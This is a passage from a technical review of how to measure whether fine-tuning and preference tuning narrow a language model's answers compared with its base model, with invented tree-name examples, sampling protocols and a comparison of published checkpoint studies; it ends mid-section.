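Comparing the models only on a fixed list of answers can hide what tuning changed. Suppose a base model gives oak 12%, maple 5% and pine 3%, with the other 80% going to answers that are not on the list, while a chat model gives oak 60%, maple 25% and pine 15%. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical, and tuning seems to have changed nothing. But tuning removed most of the variety if the missing 80% was other trees, and only taught the model to answer if it was worksheets and unfinished sentences. Results should therefore always include the total probability of the listed answers before rescaling, and samples can show what makes up the rest.

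A list drawn from chat models' answers can also omit the base model's favourite. If the base model favoured willow but the list left it out, oak might come first in both models, and a reordering would look like sharpening. A list of six answers also limits entropy to 2.58 bits. Sampling both models first, and listing everything that either of them named, mostly solves these problems.

The probability of an answer that spans several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Averaging them instead, so that long words are not at a disadvantage, can change the ranking. Suppose "oak" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and "sycamore" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.95. The model produces "sycamore" less than 1% of the time, but the geometric mean of its three probabilities is 0.204, which would rank it above "oak". Once a model has begun a long word, the remaining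 tokens are nearly certain, so including them in the average raises the word's score.

Reading only the first token causes a different error, because "red" could begin "red oak" or "redwood". "Pine" could also become "pineapple", so the calculation should include the probability that a full stop or line break follows. Capitalised and uncapitalised forms are separate tokens, so the calculation should add their probabilities. If a chat model tends to begin with "Sure" or a formatting mark, every tree will have a low probability at the first position, which is another reason to check the total before rescaling.

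### Invalid answers and matched settings

When sampling answers, the researcher must use the same rule for what counts as valid for both models, and should fix it before seeing the results. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked models for random numbers and kept sampling until each prompt had produced 2,000 valid answers. Equal counts matter because small samples make entropy look too low. If only 40% of the base model's replies are valid but all of the chat model's are, 200 requests to each give 80 valid answers from the base model and 200 from the chat model.

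They skipped any prompt for which fewer than 1% of replies were valid. That threshold is low for comparing favourite answers, because the few valid replies may come from unusual continuations. It is safer to use prompts that the base model answers validly most of the time, and to report the percentage of valid replies.

Sampling settings can themselves create differences between the models. Many researchers use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, often 90%. Suppose that a chat model gives oak 92%, maple 5% and pine 3%. A 90% threshold leaves only oak, so the model's entropy falls from 0.48 bits to zero. A base model that gives four trees 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% keeps all four, because the first three reach only 87.5%. Its entropy stays the same, so the gap between the models widens.

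Fortier and colleagues used a 90% cut in their main experiments. In their lightly fine-tuned Llama model, the top vehicle's average share was 39% with the cut and 30% without it, so the 87% for "river" would probably also be lower without one. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut measures the model's own distribution.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without a cut lowers accuracy more for base models than for tuned ones. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6 with a 90% cut, then at a temperature of 1 without one. The Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy fell from 54% to 37%, a relative drop of 31%, and the tuned version's fell from 63% to 50.5%, a relative drop of 20%. Some of the variety in a base model's answers at a temperature of 1 may therefore be mistakes, so the check for valid answers matters more for base models.

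Both models should also run on the same software at the same numerical precision. Parikh ran the finished chat version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning locally at reduced precision and compared it with the version available online. The local copy had an average surprisal of 3.57 bits, against 1.90 online, and the two had the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories. A researcher comparing a local base model with an online chat model could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of tuning.

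### Many wordings

Relying on a single prompt is riskier with a base model than with a chat model. Samanta and colleagues tried 100 openings per task and found that the base models' answers changed strongly from one opening to the next. Using several wordings guards against an unlucky choice. Researchers should calculate the entropy for each wording and then average the results, because pooling the answers would mix differences between wordings with the variety within each one. Pooling answers from different models causes the same problem.

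### Base models that have read assistants

A base model can have trained on a lot of assistant text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), researchers could not rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral had trained on other language models' output, but they considered OpenAI's older davinci-002 relatively free of such text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more exposure to it may explain why Qwen3 needed so little guidance, but this is a guess. The gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base does not contradict it, because a model can train on many assistant replies without learning the markers of a chat template.

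Some developers go further and deliberately add requests and answers, as Olmo 3's did in midtraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) converted ordinary documents into instructions and answers, about three pairs per document, and pretrained small experimental models on them. The larger of its two datasets had about 300 billion tokens. Models like these have had no post-training, but nearly all their training data consists of answered requests.

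This kind of contamination probably narrows a base model's answers, so a comparison with its chat model would understate how much assistant-style training contributed. It also makes the base model's preference for oak weaker evidence that human writing favours oak. If earlier checkpoints are available, as they are for Olmo 3, researchers can test one from before the developers added the instruction data. An older base model is a useful second check, but it cannot replace the chat model's own base because it also differs in size and training data.

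### A short protocol

1. Write at least five wordings of each question. Put three answered questions from other categories before each one, with a mix of common and unusual answers.
2. Give these prompts to both models, then run the chat model again with its own template. Test the base model with an assistant-style opening separately.
3. Use the same software and precision for both models, a temperature of 1 and no top-p cut.
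4. Cut each reply at the first line break and apply one rule for valid answers. Continue until each model has 200 valid answers per wording, and record how many replies were invalid. Replace any wording that the base model answers less than half the time.
5. List every answer that either model gave. Read the probability of each complete answer in both models, and report the total before rescaling.
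6. Calculate the modal answer, its share and the entropy for each wording, then report the average and the range.
7. If the base model may have trained on assistant text, repeat the test on an earlier checkpoint or an older base model.

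## Telling sharpening, reordering and insertion apart

Once both models have answered the same prompt, the researcher has two recall distributions and has to work out how tuning turned one into the other. Invented distributions are good practice because we already know the right diagnosis. The table uses the earlier starting distribution as the base model, followed by the two tuned versions calculated from it. One cubes every probability and rescales, and the other gives a bonus only to baobab. The last column adds a new case in which the base model names ginkgo once in 5,000 answers, so ginkgo would rarely appear in a sample of 200. After tuning, the model names ginkgo 60% of the time, and the other trees keep their proportions relative to one another.

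| | Base model | Sharpening | Reordering (baobab) | Insertion (ginkgo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Maple | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pine | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Willow | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Baobab | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Ginkgo | 0.0002 | almost 0 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| Modal share | 40% | 72% | 51% | 60% |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.04 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
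| Total variation distance from base | 0 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Base model's rank for the modal answer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

### Entropy and distance

The change in entropy is the tuned model's entropy minus the base model's. Sharpening lowers entropy by 0.86 bits but keeps the base model's favourite as the top answer. The bonus for baobab lowers entropy by only 0.14 bits, yet it produces a new top answer. Entropy and the modal share both depend on how large the probabilities are, not on which trees they belong to, so neither shows whether an answer came from the base model or from tuning.

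Entropy can rise when tuning favours a particular answer. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers, whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A reward that multiplies the odds of the rarer answer by nine makes the two equally likely, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. If the answers start out equally likely, the same reward lowers entropy from 1 bit to 0.47.

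A change in entropy also means little unless both models mostly gave valid answers. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) checked this first in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. In one task, the model had to say which of two colours of marble someone had drawn from a bag, and in another it had to pick a number from a short range. From base to chat models, entropy fell by an average of 0.50 bits in the marble task and 1.19 bits in the number task. The number result is more trustworthy because the base models assigned 82% to 96% of the probability to valid numbers, but only 30% to 54% to the two colours.

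Total variation distance measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under sharpening, oak gains 0.32 and the other trees together lose 0.32, so the distance is 0.32. The KL divergence is less practical here because, as *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains, it has no upper limit when the two distributions share no answers, and it generally can't be estimated accurately from samples.

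Total variation distance cannot distinguish the three cases either. If sharpening had raised oak to 100%, the distance would have been 0.60, the same as for ginkgo.

Some researchers instead measure how far a model's answers are from an even spread, which shows how narrow each model's answers are but not whether the base and tuned models favour the same one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that, for numbers up to 30, this distance rose from 0.135 in the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B to 0.966, almost the maximum, in the tuned version.

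### The base model's rank for the tuned favourite

The quickest way to detect a new favourite is to look up the tuned model's most common answer in the base model's ranking. If it ranks first there, tuning kept the favourite, and if it ranks lower, tuning changed it, provided the sample was large enough to rank the answers correctly.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced this measure for single tokens. They had Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 requests by always choosing its most likely next token, then looked up each token's rank in the base model given the same preceding text. They called a token unshifted if it ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. *The Imitation Game* (2026) uses the same three groups and,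 for shifted tokens, divides the token's rank in the base model by its rank in the trained model.

Most tokens in a long reply leave little choice, because they complete a word or phrase that the chat model has already begun. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of a reply, where a one-word answer stands. The figure of about 78% therefore doesn't show how many of a chat model's favourite trees were already the base model's favourites.

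Rank is also a poor measure of how unlikely an answer was. Baobab ranks fifth and ginkgo sixth, but the base model named baobab 250 times as often. A researcher should therefore report the base probability next to the rank. The boundary between reordering and insertion has to be a probability too, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero. A cut-off of 0.1% would be reasonable if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

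Samanta and colleagues combine rank and probability in one number. They take the smallest set of answers that covers 90% of a base distribution and measure the share of the tuned model's probability that falls on that set. For the invented trees, the set is oak, maple, pine and willow, and its share is 99.9% after sharpening, 49% after the bonus for baobab and 38% after the insertion of ginkgo. The measure clearly separates sharpening from the other two cases here, but only because baobab was outside the set. If willow had received the bonus, the share would have risen and the reordering would have looked like sharpening.

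Samanta and colleagues took the base model's distribution for each of 100 openings and used the one closest to the fine-tuned model's answers. With 100 distributions to choose from, at least one is likely to match fairly closely even if tuning did not start from it, so their method is more likely to find that the base model already had the pattern. Deciding in advance which prompts to use avoids this problem.

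### The log ratio as an implicit reward

The measures so far reduce each pair of distributions to one number or cover only the top answer. To see how every answer changed, we can take the natural logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its base probability. This value is positive if the answer became more common and negative if it became rarer.

| Answer | Sharpening | Reordering (baobab) | Insertion (ginkgo) |
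|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.59 | −0.67 | −0.92 |
| Maple | −0.35 | −0.67 | −0.92 |
| Pine | −0.80 | −0.67 | −0.92 |
| Willow | −2.18 | −0.67 | −0.92 |
| Baobab | −3.57 | 2.33 | −0.92 |
| Ginkgo | −14.6 | −0.67 | 8.01 |

Under sharpening, the values fall steadily from the most common tree to the rarest. In each of the other two columns, all the trees but one have the same value.

Rafailov and colleagues show why this ratio is informative. Their solution for the ideal tuned model is *t* = *b* × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

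*r* = β ln(*t* / *b*) + β ln *Z*

*Z* is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the reward is β ln(*t* / *b*) plus a constant for that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call β ln(*t* / *b*) an implicit reward because the two sets of probabilities determine the reward up to that constant.

The constant does not affect the ideal tuned model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not affect the raters' predicted choices either. It also cancels when we subtract one answer's log ratio from another's for the same prompt. In the baobab column, 2.33 minus −0.67 is 3.00, which recovers the bonus of 3β exactly. But we can't compare baobab's 2.33 with the log ratio for "mango" in answers to "Name a fruit", because that prompt has a different constant.

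In this formula, *b* normally comes from the model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the raw base model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model for a dialogue experiment, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. A log ratio between a chat model and its base model is therefore the sum of the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Suppose fine-tuning had raised the probability of ginkgo from 0.0002 to 0.30, and preference tuning had then doubled it to 0.60. Of the total of 8.01, 7.31 would come from the example answers and 0.69 from the raters' preferences. Calling the whole 8.01 an implicit reward would wrongly attribute the effect of the example answers to the raters' preferences.

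We can also calculate an implicit reward for any two distributions that give every answer some probability, even if they have nothing to do with preferences. The result is a reward that would have produced the change from one distribution to the other, but it isn't evidence that anyone trained the model on such a reward.

### Plotting tuned against base probabilities

The pattern in the log ratios is easier to see in a plot where each answer is a point, with its log probability under the base model on the horizontal axis and its log probability under the tuned model on the vertical axis. If tuning changed nothing, all the points lie on a line with a slope of 1.

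Sharpening by a power makes the line steeper. If typicality bias is the only influence, the formula from earlier becomes

ln *t* = (1 + α/β) × ln *b* + constant

and the sharpened trees lie on a line with a slope of 3. A specific preference instead lifts one point off the line. In the baobab case, the other trees lie on a line with a slope of 1, and baobab is 3 units above it. Ginkgo is 8.9 units above its line and much further to the left, since its base probability was so low. In this plot, reordering and insertion differ only in how far left the raised point starts.

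The plot can also reveal a preference for an answer that doesn't become the most common one. When the earlier example combined an exponent of 3 with a bonus of 3β for baobab, baobab got less than 3% of the answers. Oak was still first, which would suggest pure sharpening, but on the plot baobab would be 3 units above the line through the other trees.

A lower temperature produces a straight line with a slope above 1, because the slope is 1/*T*. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) treats keeping the same top answer as a defining property of temperature scaling. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the temperature cannot move probability to answers the base model ranks low. Even a temperature high enough to make the five main trees equally likely would give baobab at most 20%, well below its share of 51% after tuning.

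This suggests a simple numerical check, which is to find the temperature at which the base distribution comes closest to the tuned one and measure the remaining distance. For the sharpened trees, that distance is zero at a temperature of 1/3.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried something similar with whole solutions to competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled from the base model with each solution's probability raised to the fourth power, but this did no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely token. They recovered 90.5% of the gain by using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, which was at about 4% of positions. Sharpening therefore did not seem to explain the improvement, but part of the failure may be due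 to the sampling method, which only approximates the sharpened distribution and nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition. One-word answers avoid this problem because researchers can raise each answer's probability to a power directly.

The plot follows from the formula for the ideal tuned model, and it is not an established test. Before relying on it, researchers would need to try it on models trained with known rewards. There are several ways it could mislead:

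- Sharpening need not follow a straight line. Any rising curve keeps the answers in order, and training that stops early may well produce one.
- A steep line does not prove that raters preferred familiar text. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that mostly say "oak" could produce much the same picture.
- Trees may differ slightly in reward for many small reasons, which would scatter the points. With only five or six points, almost any scatter can look like a line with one exception.
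- If several rare trees all received a bonus, the fitted line would tilt towards them and hide the preference. Fitting the line to the common answers only would help.

### Answers missing from the base sample

Insertion is the easiest of the three to diagnose by mistake, because it is inferred from not seeing an answer in the base model's samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of never appearing in 200 samples. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that the base model could not produce it.

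Wu and colleagues give a formula for what a researcher may conclude. If an answer does not appear in *n* independent samples, then with 95% confidence its probability is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Base samples without the answer | Upper limit on its probability (95% confidence) | Chance of missing an answer with probability 0.01 | Chance of missing one with probability 0.001 |
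|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | less than 0.01% | 0.7% |

If ginkgo never appears in 200 samples from the base model, a researcher could say that the base model names it less than 1.5% of the time. Since the tuned model names it 60% of the time, tuning made it at least 40 times as common. This is strong evidence of a new favourite, but it does not show whether tuning reordered the answers or inserted one. Showing that ginkgo falls below a cut-off of 0.1% would take about 3,000 base-model samples with no ginkgo.

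Experiments by Wu and colleagues show how much the number of samples can matter. They compared a reasoning model with its starting model, which had already been fine-tuned to some extent. On a set of dice problems, the starting model solved practically none when it had four attempts at each, while the trained model solved 82%. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved them all. A researcher who stopped at four attempts would have concluded that training had added a new ability.

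Small samples also distort the other measures. In the tree example, two sets of 200 answers from the same base model would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average, and two sets of 20 by about 0.23. Sampling the base model twice shows how much of a measured distance is noise.

Sampling error affects log ratios most, because they depend on the rarest answers. After sharpening, baobab has a probability of 0.14%, so 200 samples would miss it about three times in four, and its log ratio would be minus infinity. If it appeared once, its estimated probability would be 0.5%, more than three times the true value, which would make the line on the plot look less steep than it is. Reading the probabilities directly removes this error. For a chat model that can only be sampled, it is safer to leave the rarest answers off the plot and state how many were left out.

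## Which training stage does the narrowing

Comparing a chat model with its base model measures the total effect of post-training. Comparing checkpoints from the end of each stage shows how much of that total each stage contributed. Suppose the entropy of the answers to "Name a tree" is 3 bits in the base model, 1.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.2 after preference tuning and 1.1 after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning then accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 bits lost, or 79%.

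Checkpoints from between training stages are available for Olmo, Tülu and Zephyr. Qwen3-14B lost the most variety in Liu's comparison of base and tuned models, but its developers have published no such checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell at which stage the loss occurred.

Even with every checkpoint available, the subtraction only measures a stage's effect on the model the previous stage produced. The 0.3 bits lost in preference tuning are its effect on a fine-tuned model, and its effect on the base model could be much larger. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by training models along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, with DPO or reinforcement learning added, and with both added in either order. Supervised fine-tuning still comes first in all five, because without it the models would not answer in the required format. Most of the evidence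 on narrowing comes from released models, each of which took only one path.

### Three lines from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested opinions. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. To measure variety, they used a separate program to represent the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between these lists.

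Olmo's developers had trained three lines of models from the same base. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and two other models had written its 2.3 million or so fine-tuning examples. The Instruct line answers directly and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The RL-Zero line skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

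| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for the Instruct line is the net result of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The first produced the Think model, which lost 62% compared with the base model. The second started from that model and recovered 24 points, so supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that a model picks up the variety of its examples.

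Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the fine-tuning data determines when the loss occurs, and they advise developers not to rely on one or two models to write the examples. This is plausible, but the two model lines also differed in other ways. The Instruct model had two rounds of fine-tuning, and its examples left out the reasoning. A clean test would be to fine-tune the same base model on two equally large sets of examples, one from two sources and one from twenty.

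Reasoning before they answer does not seem to explain the Think models' loss of variety. When they had to answer without reasoning first, their accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but their answers were hardly more varied.

Some of the lost variety was also desirable to lose, because it consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. Less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests, where training had mostly removed wrong programs.

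The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from human preferences, because a program checked the answers in this training. The RL-Zero models had also changed less in other respects. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, and they solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A model that has barely changed will naturally keep most of its variety. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same mathematics problems, but an average of only 5% over all tasks.

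### One-word answers at each stage

The closest evidence to free recall comes from Parikh, who put the 96 census questions to the checkpoints of three open models, 20 times each. These are the average entropies in bits:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
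| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest drop in all three. It also brought the answers closer to those of the 105 models in the census. In Olmo 3.1 32B, average surprisal against the other models' answers fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44, then to 2.18 and 2.15. Tülu's surprisal fell from 8.69 to 5.62 and then rose slightly to 5.92.

A stage that barely changes the entropy can still change individual answers. "Serendipity" first appeared in Olmo 3.1 32B after supervised fine-tuning, with a share of 14%. Its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

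Part of the first drop comes from the base models learning to answer at all, and the probabilities give a rough idea of how large that part is. In samples from Olmo 3.1 32B, the census's most popular answers rose from 23% of the total to 54% at supervised fine-tuning. In Parikh's comparison of probabilities over a short list of popular answers, the favourite's share rose only from 44% to 58%. That comparison excludes unusable continuations, but it also excludes trees not on the list, so it probably understates the narrowing. The true effect on the model's preferences is likely between the two gains, 14 and 31 percentage points.

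### Requests for a stated distribution

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee measured the total variation distance from the requested distribution and averaged it across five targets, including a fair coin and an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5. For a fair coin, a distance of 0.34 means one side comes up 84% of the time.

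The average distance rose at every training stage of Olmo 2 7B, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. DPO added slightly more (0.090) than supervised fine-tuning (0.085).

Three further experiments help explain the rise. One used Mistral 7B, whose tuned version had supervised fine-tuning but, according to public descriptions, no RLHF. Its average distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45, a bigger increase than in Llama 3.1 8B, which had RLHF and went from 0.19 to 0.34.

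Another comparison tested whether any additional training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5's developers made a coding model by continuing to pretrain the base model on trillions more tokens, without training it to follow instructions. The coding model's distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540. More training does not narrow answers by itself, so the kind of training must matter.

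The most direct experiment varied the size of the tuning update. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a number from 0 to 1.25, and added the result back to the base model. A multiplier of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 gives a model a quarter further from the base in the same direction. They gave every version the same prompt with three examples.

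| Multiple of the update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to final model | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grew as the update was scaled up in both models, apart from a flat start in Olmo. The average probability of the top answer also rose in both. In Qwen, it went from 59% to 85% at the full update and to 95% with larger updates. The chat template cannot have caused this, because the prompt never changed. The Olmo result also shows that supervised fine-tuning narrows answers even when the base model has examples of the format to follow. The experiment can't show which training examples were responsible, because it scales the effects of all of them together.

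### The case for DPO

Liu reaches a different conclusion, that DPO is the main cause. The evidence comes mostly from Zephyr, which its developers built from Mistral 7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Liu measured the three versions in several ways on the same 200 TruthfulQA questions:

| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with all ten answers in one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
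| Average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Average entropy per token (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |

Liu relies mainly on the first row, which represents zero, three and eight questions. The average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at each stage, so the average gives no reason to single out DPO.

Counting only complete collapses, where all ten answers are the same, tends to make the last stage look responsible for the narrowing. Suppose a model's favourite answer has a share of 50% before tuning, 70% after one stage and 90% after the next. Each stage adds 20 points, but the chance that all ten answers are the favourite is its share to the tenth power, which rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Nearly all the complete collapses therefore appear at the second stage, and they would even if the two stages were swapped.

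Entropy per token is better evidence for Liu's view, because 70% of its drop occurred during DPO. But it measures the model's uncertainty at each step of a reply of up to 100 tokens, and much of that uncertainty is about wording. A model's phrasing could become more predictable without changing which answer it is most likely to give.

In Tülu 3, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning, which does not support the conclusion either. Liu concludes that the effect of DPO depends on the training recipe. This seems right, and it means that Zephyr alone can't show which stage matters most in general.

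### Why the results differ

Two studies of the same four Olmo 2 checkpoints show how much the result depends on the measure. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) collected ten responses to each of 300 prompts from every checkpoint. They then fed the responses to each prompt, one after another, into a separate base model. If the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. The score is how unpredictable the last response remains, multiplied by a factor that penalises implausible text.

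On the larger of two prompt sets, the score fell from 0.481 to 0.329 at supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.286 and 0.281. Supervised fine-tuning thus accounts for 76% of the loss, compared with 41% on Jang and colleagues' measure. (The text calls the drop at DPO statistically significant on both prompt sets, but a table gives a *p*-value of 1.0 for the larger one. This looks like an error, since the drop was fairly consistent across prompts.)

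The following table shows the results so far as rounded shares of each model's total loss of variety. A negative share means that variety increased at that stage.

| Study | Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | Distance in meaning | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Distance in meaning | 58% | 35% | 8% |
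| Parikh | Olmo 3.1 32B | Entropy of one-word answers | 88% | 10% | 3% |
| Parikh | Olmo 3 7B | Entropy of one-word answers | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Parikh | Tülu 3 8B | Entropy of one-word answers | 108% | 5% | −13% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Olmo 2 7B | Remaining surprise | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Jang and colleagues | Olmo 2 7B | Distance from a requested distribution | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Number of groups | 51% | 49% | – |
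| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Entropy per token | 30% | 70% | – |

Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues had the Think line write stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Liu's groups depend on spelling, which may be why they hardly changed in Tülu. In Parikh's census, however, Tülu's one-word answers lost about one bit of entropy at supervised fine-tuning.

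Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how the studies prompted the base models. Parikh gave them no examples, and neither did Khoriaty and colleagues. Both attribute most of the loss to supervised fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues gave their base model three examples and found that supervised fine-tuning accounted for a much smaller share. Khoriaty and colleagues' score penalizes implausible text, but a fluent continuation that ignores the request is still plausible, so it can still inflate the base model's measured diversity. The studies also used different tasks, so this explanation is tentative. Giving every checkpoint the same prompt with examples, and counting only valid answers, would show how much diversity is actually lost in supervised fine-tuning.

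Fortier and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the base model and comparing only the later checkpoints of two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models on 100 open-ended requests. The responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. The ranking of requests by how uniform their responses were also changed little between stages, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. The narrowing was therefore in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, but without the base model, the study cannot show how much of it existed before that stage.

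Learning a format may also be enough to bring out a favourite. Fortier and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a Llama model on examples that included 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model had clear favourites for four of the five test topics, though none of those favourites appeared in its training examples. Entropy could therefore drop at supervised fine-tuning because a model learns to give a kind of answer for which it already had a strong preference.

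The order of the stages also matters. DPO removed 23 points of variety from the Instruct line and only 4 from the Think line. Think had less variety left to lose, but that explains only part of the difference, because DPO removed 37% of what remained in Instruct and 11% in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect when a model's answers are already alike. The two lines also used different preference pairs, which could explain some of the gap.

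Both lines still ended with about the same amount of variety. If supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning would each reduce a model to about 35% of its original variety on their own, whichever came first would appear to do nearly all the narrowing. Skipping that stage would preserve almost no additional variety, because the other stage would narrow the model just as much. The released checkpoints are not enough to rule this out. Testing it would require a base model that had preference tuning without supervised fine-tuning, and RL-Zero is not a substitute because its rewards came from programs.

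### What this means for blaming RLHF

Mistral's answers narrowed without RLHF, so the common claim that RLHF causes mode collapse, which Janus also made at first, cannot be the general explanation if taken literally. Olmo, Tülu and Zephyr all learned preferences through DPO, so their checkpoints don't measure the effect of RLHF.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests this more directly, using a public set of models that includes one trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest fall in the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens. It left the branching factor at 2.35, which DPO then reduced to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19, a fall of about 0.1 bits per token in each case. A version that repeated DPO over several rounds kept more of the variety. Because DPO and PPO had similar effects,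 results for DPO may be a reasonable guide to RLHF. However, this was one set of models on one task, and an average over a whole story is weak evidence about the first word of an answer.

The evidence supports only the claim that post-training narrows answers and that supervised fine-tuning usually accounts for the largest measured share. The further narrowing from preference tuning ranges from almost none to about as much as from supervised fine-tuning, except by Liu's token measure, where it is more than twice as much. Parikh's results are the best guide for "Name a tree". They put most of the drop in variety at supervised fine-tuning, though some of that drop comes from the model learning to answer the question.

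Someone who has only a base model and its finished chat model can attribute the difference between them to post-training, but not to a particular stage. The stage matters to a developer who wants more varied answers. A higher β or less biased preference pairs can limit how much variety preference tuning removes, but if two models wrote all the fine-tuning examples, much of the variety may be gone before preference tuning begins.

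## Whether the favoured answer was already in the base model

Tuning could cause all of the narrowing in a chat model's answers even if the base model already had the same favourite, so two seemingly contradictory conclusions from the studies above could both be right. Liu, who measured how much narrower the answers became, concludes from the two versions of Qwen3-14B that alignment caused the narrowing and pretraining did not. Fortier and colleagues, who looked at which answer the models narrowed to, conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies habits from pretraining but cannot introduce new ones.

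For everyday categories, most of the evidence suggests that the answer chat models favour comes from pretraining. It was usually among the base model's leading answers, and often first. There are exceptions, and several of the experiments don't fully support their conclusions.

### Presence and salience

Almost every answer is present in a base model, but few are salient, and which ones are salient depends on the text that comes before. Suppose that a base model completes three different openings, and that a fine-tuned model gives the same answers after all three:

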